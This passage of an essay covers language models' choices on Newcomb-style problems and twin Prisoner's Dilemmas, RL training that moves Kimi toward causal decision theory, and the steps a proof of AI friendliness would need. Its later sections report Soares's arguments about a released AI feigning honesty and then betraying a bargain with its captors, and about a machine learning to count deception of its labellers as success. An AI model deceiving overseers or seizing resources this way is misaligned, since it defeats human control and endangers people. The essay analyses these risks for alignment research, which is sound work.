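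The author then cut the million-dollar prize to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991, and both are worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 ≈ $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese models, switched to taking both boxes. The author suspected that models which switched had never been reasoning from principle, but an EDT or FDT agent would switch too, unless the predictor was right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok, from xAI, calculated about the same two values and still took one box. These were single conversations, and small changes in wording altered how confident the models were.

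### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues tested models' behavior rather than their opinions. They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each setting. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

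Six models defected at 0% similarity, cooperated more as similarity rose, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

Kundu and colleagues define a "similarity equilibrium" to describe the common pattern. When both players follow the same strategy, a player who considers switching assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. The players are in equilibrium if no switch looks profitable under this assumption. With the usual payoffs, a player who considers abandoning mutual cooperation expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, and one who considers abandoning mutual defection expects 2b. If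 b is above one half, the first is less than the 2 from cooperating and the second is more than the 1 from defecting, so cooperation is the only equilibrium. If b is zero, the definition reduces to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player treats the other's choice as fixed.

The models' written reasoning fits this account fairly well. A second model checked it for 17 kinds of justification and found that the players mostly tried to maximise their own payoff and rarely showed concern for the total. Appeals to Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the two were the same model.

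But some models cooperated when they had no good reason to. Kundu and colleagues told the models which test had produced the similarity score, and in some cases it was a series of random die rolls or coin tosses. Matching die rolls are no evidence of how another player will decide, yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A TDT agent wouldn't cooperate on such grounds, and anyone who can invent a similarity score can exploit a model that does.

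The models were also poor judges of real similarity. In another experiment, pairs of models received scores based on their actual answers to a set of questions. Either the experimenters calculated the score, usually from how often the answers agreed, or each model read the other's answers and explanations and made its own estimate. The average payoffs, on a scale where 1 means that everyone defects and 2 that everyone cooperates, were:

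| Questions behind the score | Calculated score | Model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomblike problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The models often gave different answers to the expert questions, and players who saw the calculated score almost always defected. When the models read each other's explanations, they rated themselves as much more similar and cooperated far more. It isn't obvious which score was the better guide, because two models can disagree about chemistry and still reason alike about a Prisoner's Dilemma.

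### Training against copies

A model that cooperates with its copies may stop doing so after further training. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other player was another instance of Kimi with the same instructions. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

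For each version, the researchers sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average payoff against the other 15. The training then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate:

- A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages (11 − 4) / 15 ≈ 0.47.
- A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 24 / 15 = 1.6.
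- The average for the whole group is 0.75.

The training therefore favours defection, as it would with any other mixture. If it continues until every answer defects, each earns 0, whereas each would have earned 1 if all had cooperated. A result from Bell and colleagues may explain why. When a learner plays a symmetric game against its own policy, the strongly ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only such policy is to defect. Their theorem covers value-based learners. Kimi's training worked differently, but it also compared single actions while the rest of the group stayed fixed.

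Training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But it never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma.

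The researchers chose this setup to produce the effect with few resources, and they don't expect a developer to train a commercial model on games that so closely resemble the twin dilemma. They think broader training with several agents could have a similar, though perhaps much weaker, effect, and that deliberate training towards another theory might easily cancel it.

### Opinions, conduct and self-modification

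A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem is weak evidence of how it will act. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues) says that nobody had yet rigorously tested whether models have consistent preferences that influence what they do. A model's behavior in an experiment is better evidence, but it can change with small details. When Kundu and colleagues didn't state the source of a similarity score, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating at the highest scores, but it cooperated at high rates when they named a source. Models may also respond to what they think a puzzle is for. Before its training, Kimi remarked in its reasoning during one game that many such puzzles are designed to elicit cooperation with a copy.

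None of these experiments let a model rewrite itself, so neither kind of evidence shows what a model would do if it could. A tiling theorem would not have protected Kimi either, because Kimi moved towards CDT through the researchers' training and not by its own choice.

One question in the DTBench set bears more closely on successors. A programmer named Alice is building an AI agent, and her AI assistant notices that the agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. The model being tested has to decide whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, according to a team member's comment under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The team labels the question "confounded" because a model could favour EDT and still think that an assistant has no duty to raise the matter.

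## What would a proof of friendliness need besides a decision theory?

A proof that an AI is friendly would have to connect what is good for people with what a physical machine does. Nobody has written one, but its general form is clear. Let G be a function that gives every possible history of the world a number for how good it is for people, and let U be the machine's utility function. The designers would have to establish five things:

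| Step | What the designers must establish | Does decision theory address it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Values | A formal definition of G | No |
| 2. Reference | U, which uses the terms of the machine's own model of the world, agrees with G about real histories | Only in part |
| 3. Choice | The design selects the policy with the highest expected U | Yes |
| 4. Preservation | Every successor the machine builds also satisfies steps 2 and 3 | Yes |
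| 5. Implementation | The running machine does what the design specifies, whatever its input | No |

Suppose that U never differs from G by more than some small amount, ε. If π is the policy with the highest expected U and ρ is any other policy, then:

E(G | π) ≥ E(U | π) − ε ≥ E(U | ρ) − ε ≥ E(G | ρ) − 2ε

So by the machine's own probabilities, its policy is at most 2ε worse for people than the best one available. An updateless agent takes those probabilities from its prior, so a bad prior could still lead it to a policy that is bad for people.

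This argument needs U to be nearly right about every history, not just most of them. Suppose a machine compares 1,000 plans. It values 999 of them correctly, at between 0 and 100, but assigns a value of 1,000 to a plan that is really worth −1,000. Its average error is only 2 per plan, yet it chooses the disastrous one. Improving the machine's decision procedure wouldn't help, because the procedure already picks the plan with the highest assigned value.

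### Where the values come from

TDT and UDT both take the utility function as an input. UDT also requires translating people's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai called a faithful translation "a second major open problem", alongside uncertainty about mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein likewise assume that a utility function can describe the agent's preferences, and do not address its contents.

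A comment under Dai's post compares an AI to engineering software. An engineer can enter a building plan and the laws of mechanics, and the computer will work out whether the building will stand. This works because people can write down both the plan and the laws. They can't write down their preferences, although they use them all the time, and the commenter thought a full statement of them would be too big for programmers to enter. A computer could do the huge calculations that people can't, but it doesn't have their preferences.

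Yudkowsky proposed describing the values indirectly, an approach he called "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. The AI would aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Everyone would count equally at the start, though the extrapolation might show that people would prefer some other weighting. One supporter describes the idea as an informal account of how humanity could specify its values, not as the specification itself.

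For a proof, this replaces one hard definition with another. Instead of defining "good", the designers have to define what a person would want after learning more. The answer may depend on what the person learns first and who explains it. The designers also need a rule for cases where people would still disagree.

### Making the values refer to the right things

Even a complete definition of what is good for people would have to mention people, and the machine's model of the world may have no such category. If one of the world-programs in Dai's design tracks particles, something has to identify which patterns of particles are people and which of those people are doing well.

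Soares uses a much simpler goal to show how hard this is. Suppose people wanted only diamonds. They might tell the machine that a diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others in a tetrahedral pattern. That definition is in English, so someone still has to connect it to the machine's own way of representing matter. If the machine later adopts a better theory of physics in which atoms are not basic objects, someone or something has to make the connection again.

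Designers could instead give the machine examples and let it learn the concept. Soares thinks this would go wrong by default, because people sometimes label the examples incorrectly. Suppose they label 1,000 outcomes as good or bad, and are fooled into labeling 20 bad outcomes as good. The rule "what is good" matches 980 of the labels, whereas "what people would label good" matches all 1,000. A machine that picks the best-fitting rule will learn the second one and then count a successful deception as a good outcome.

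Step 2 concerns what the machine's utility function refers to. A machine can understand exactly what its makers meant by their labels and still pursue something else. The step is therefore still needed even if, as one reader objected, a superintelligent machine would know what people had meant, probably better than they did.

Decision theory contributes to step 2 only where the machine's model has to represent which parts of the world depend on the machine's own decisions. Under TDT and UDT, representing this dependence requires an account of logical counterfactuals.

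### Would such an agent be kind anyway?

Agents that follow these theories cooperate in cases where CDT agents defect, but that doesn't mean they would treat people well if their designers got the values wrong. Soares and Fallenstein stress that when two UDT agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each is only trying to get a higher score for itself and doesn't care about the other's payoff.

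In 2022, Soares argued that this kind of cooperation would not extend to humans. In his variation on Newcomb's problem, someone fills the boxes without considering what the agent would do. An FDT agent then takes both boxes, because leaving one behind would not affect what they contain. For the same reason, it defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, unless it expects to meet other agents who would hold this against it.

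Suppose people can keep an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips locked up, but might offer to release it in return for half the universe. Let h be the probability that they release an AI that would keep this bargain, and t the probability that they release one that would break it. If the whole universe is worth 1 to the AI, a policy of keeping the bargain is worth h/2 and a policy of breaking it is worth t, so the AI keeps the bargain only if h is more than twice t. If people can't tell the two kinds of AI apart, h and t are equal, and breaking the bargain is worth twice as much as keeping it.

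Soares thought people would have great difficulty telling an honest AI from one that planned to betray them, since the treacherous one would have every reason to look honest. The bargain would also have to state what the AI should build with people's half of the universe, which again requires steps 1 and 2. He concluded that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to make such a deal could probably build a Friendly AI instead.

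He also rejected rewarding the AI afterwards. If people receive half the universe and give back 1% of the total, the AI ends up with 51% when it could have had everything.

Some readers thought that this ruled out large bargains but not small ones. An AI might spare a millionth or a trillionth of its resources, which could still support everyone now alive. In the terms used above, an AI that gives up a share s gains by keeping the bargain if h × (1 − s) > t. When s is one millionth, people need only be about one part in a million more likely to release the honest AI. Soares answered that after its release, a superintelligent AI could study the people who had released it and become almost certain that they had not checked the right thing. He would expect this even if the AI stood to lose only one star system, or about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within reach. That level of confidence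 takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide.

Other replies depended on outside help. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly branches and every branch is real, so people in branches where Friendly AI succeeded might offer resources to AIs that would spare people in branches where it failed. Soares doubted that such offers would achieve much. A 20% chance of success doesn't necessarily mean that a fifth of the branches succeed, because the outcome may already be nearly settled one way or the other. The survivors would also have to offer resources to many AIs with different goals. He allowed that someone might trade resources for a small human refuge, but people would then depend on the compassion of strangers rather than on the AI's decision theory.

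One suggestion did rely on decision theory. An AI could be so updateless that it made its choices using a prior under which it might have had human values. It might then help people as part of a policy that served all the goals it could have had. Another reader asked why an AI that already knew its goals would adopt this policy. Its designers could build the policy in from the start, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give each possible goal, which is again a question about values.

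Christiano has argued that an AI might be at least slightly kind to people, much as people are to animals. His claim is about what training would lead an AI to want, and an AI could want that under any decision theory. A little kindness also may not be enough. One critic expected an AI to spare a tiny share of its resources for people, but still thought it might kill a great many of them in a conflict or because it was in a hurry.

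### What people can now prove about software

Step 5 has become much easier since Yudkowsky and Dai proposed their theories. Proving that a program behaves as specified used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

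The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see if any of them make it fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned these tests into statements that a computer could check. Each statement has roughly this form:

For every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

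An assertion is a check that programmers write into their own code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. Claude wrote proofs for 239 test programs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. In a separate part of the project, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data-compression format, conforms to the published standard.

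The zlib result is the closest to what step 5 requires. If designers could specify a decision procedure as exactly as the standard specifies zlib, they could try to prove that a program follows it. Proof-based UDT is exact enough, but it requires a halting oracle, so no program can follow it.

A proof of this kind also covers less than people often assume. The crash proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor, with a modelled version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory, and EconoTimes points out that the libraries may still have other bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that nobody should speak of "formally verified software", because only particular properties of software can be verified. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. Keles notes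 that even the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, two celebrated verified systems, had bugs. Anthropic and Theorem removed the need to trust the compiler by working on compiled code.

How closely the model matches the machine would matter a great deal for an AI that looked for unusual ways to reach its goals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this match among the main factors that determine the quality of a formal proof. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an oscillator in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio. The radio picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, which a correct proof about the simulated circuit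 would not have covered.

Designers of a neural network could prove that a computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but the network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that come from training. Nobody has written a standard for what those numbers should compute. To complete step 5, the designers would have to show that the network as a whole carries out a known decision procedure with a known goal.

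### Why "good for people" is harder to prove than "doesn't crash"

A proof of friendliness needs a definition of a good outcome for people, because without one there is no statement for Claude to prove or for Rocq to check. Programmers agree on how to define a crash, which is a fact about the state of a computer. But people disagree about which outcomes are good, and whether an outcome is good for people depends on the whole world outside the computer, perhaps for centuries.

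Keles thinks ordinary software has the same difficulty. A database is like a car's engine, because engineers can describe exactly what it has to do. A user interface is more like the car's seat. It has to suit the people who use it, and designers have guidelines for this but no formula. They can still prove individual facts about an interface, but Keles doubts that any single property would make it correct. A Friendly AI would be an extreme case, since its entire purpose is to suit people.

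Making proofs easier to find therefore doesn't bring us much closer to completing steps 1 and 2. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as AI takes over the work of finding proofs, the bottleneck becomes specifying what the software should do and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a verification company and are writing about ordinary code, where the person who wants the software can usually say when it has gone wrong.

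Designers could instead prove narrower properties, for example that an AI's program never writes to certain files or always stops on command. Such properties are much more like "doesn't crash" than friendliness is, and they could be very useful. But they don't guarantee friendliness, because an AI could have all of them and still use its permitted actions in ways that harm people.

### What was the research for?

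Decision theory addresses only part of such a proof, but people at MIRI gave it a lot of attention. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise account of what the best decision is, rather than an algorithm for a real AI to run. Their reason was that any practical AI would have to approximate the best decision, and it is hard to trust an approximation without knowing what it approximates. Testing could not replace this understanding, since a machine more capable than its makers might face situations they had never imagined.

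They also considered having the AI work out which decision theory people would have wanted if they had had more time to think, in case the problem proved too hard or powerful AI arrived before it was solved. This resembles Yudkowsky's indirect approach to values. The AI would try to predict people's considered judgement rather than rely on its own.

However, the AI would need some way of making decisions while it worked this out, and the designers would have to trust that method enough to rely on it in the meantime. Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that anyone understood decision theory well enough even for this. Starting with CDT would not avoid the problem, because CDT is also incompletely specified, and the designers would still have to define the AI's options and observations. The fallback changes which questions are most urgent, but the designers would still have a good deal of decision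 theory to work out.

Critics doubted that safe AI depended on this work. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued that theories of ideal agents were unlikely to apply to advanced AI systems, which would probably come from machine learning. He saw more promise in training systems to reason as people do, an approach he associated with Christiano. Such a system could learn to make decisions from human examples, so nobody would need to write down a decision theory for it.

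This objection is strong if the first powerful systems work under close supervision, because people can then correct an odd choice before it does much harm. It is weaker for a system that will rewrite itself or bargain with other AIs where people can't see it. Human examples also don't settle what the system should learn, since people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years.

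The dispute over the theories has more than two sides. Christiano preferred the machine-learning route but thought updateless theories were obviously better suited to an AI than CDT or EDT. He thought the disagreement with academic philosophers was mostly about which question a decision theory should answer. Dai valued decision theory research for what it might reveal about rationality and about how an AI with a bad decision procedure could fail. He wrote in 2019 that the research was not meant to provide a specification for a superintelligent AI, or an argument that such an AI was free of flaws. On that view, the research could succeed without supplying step 3 of a proof.

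In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would take priority over research, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to make superintelligent AI safe in time. Its agent foundations team, which had studied these questions, left later that year. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

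The research continues on a smaller scale elsewhere, in Demski's work on tiling, Meulemans and colleagues' work on agents that predict themselves, and Oesterheld's tests of trained models. These tests don't require first deciding what an ideal agent would choose.
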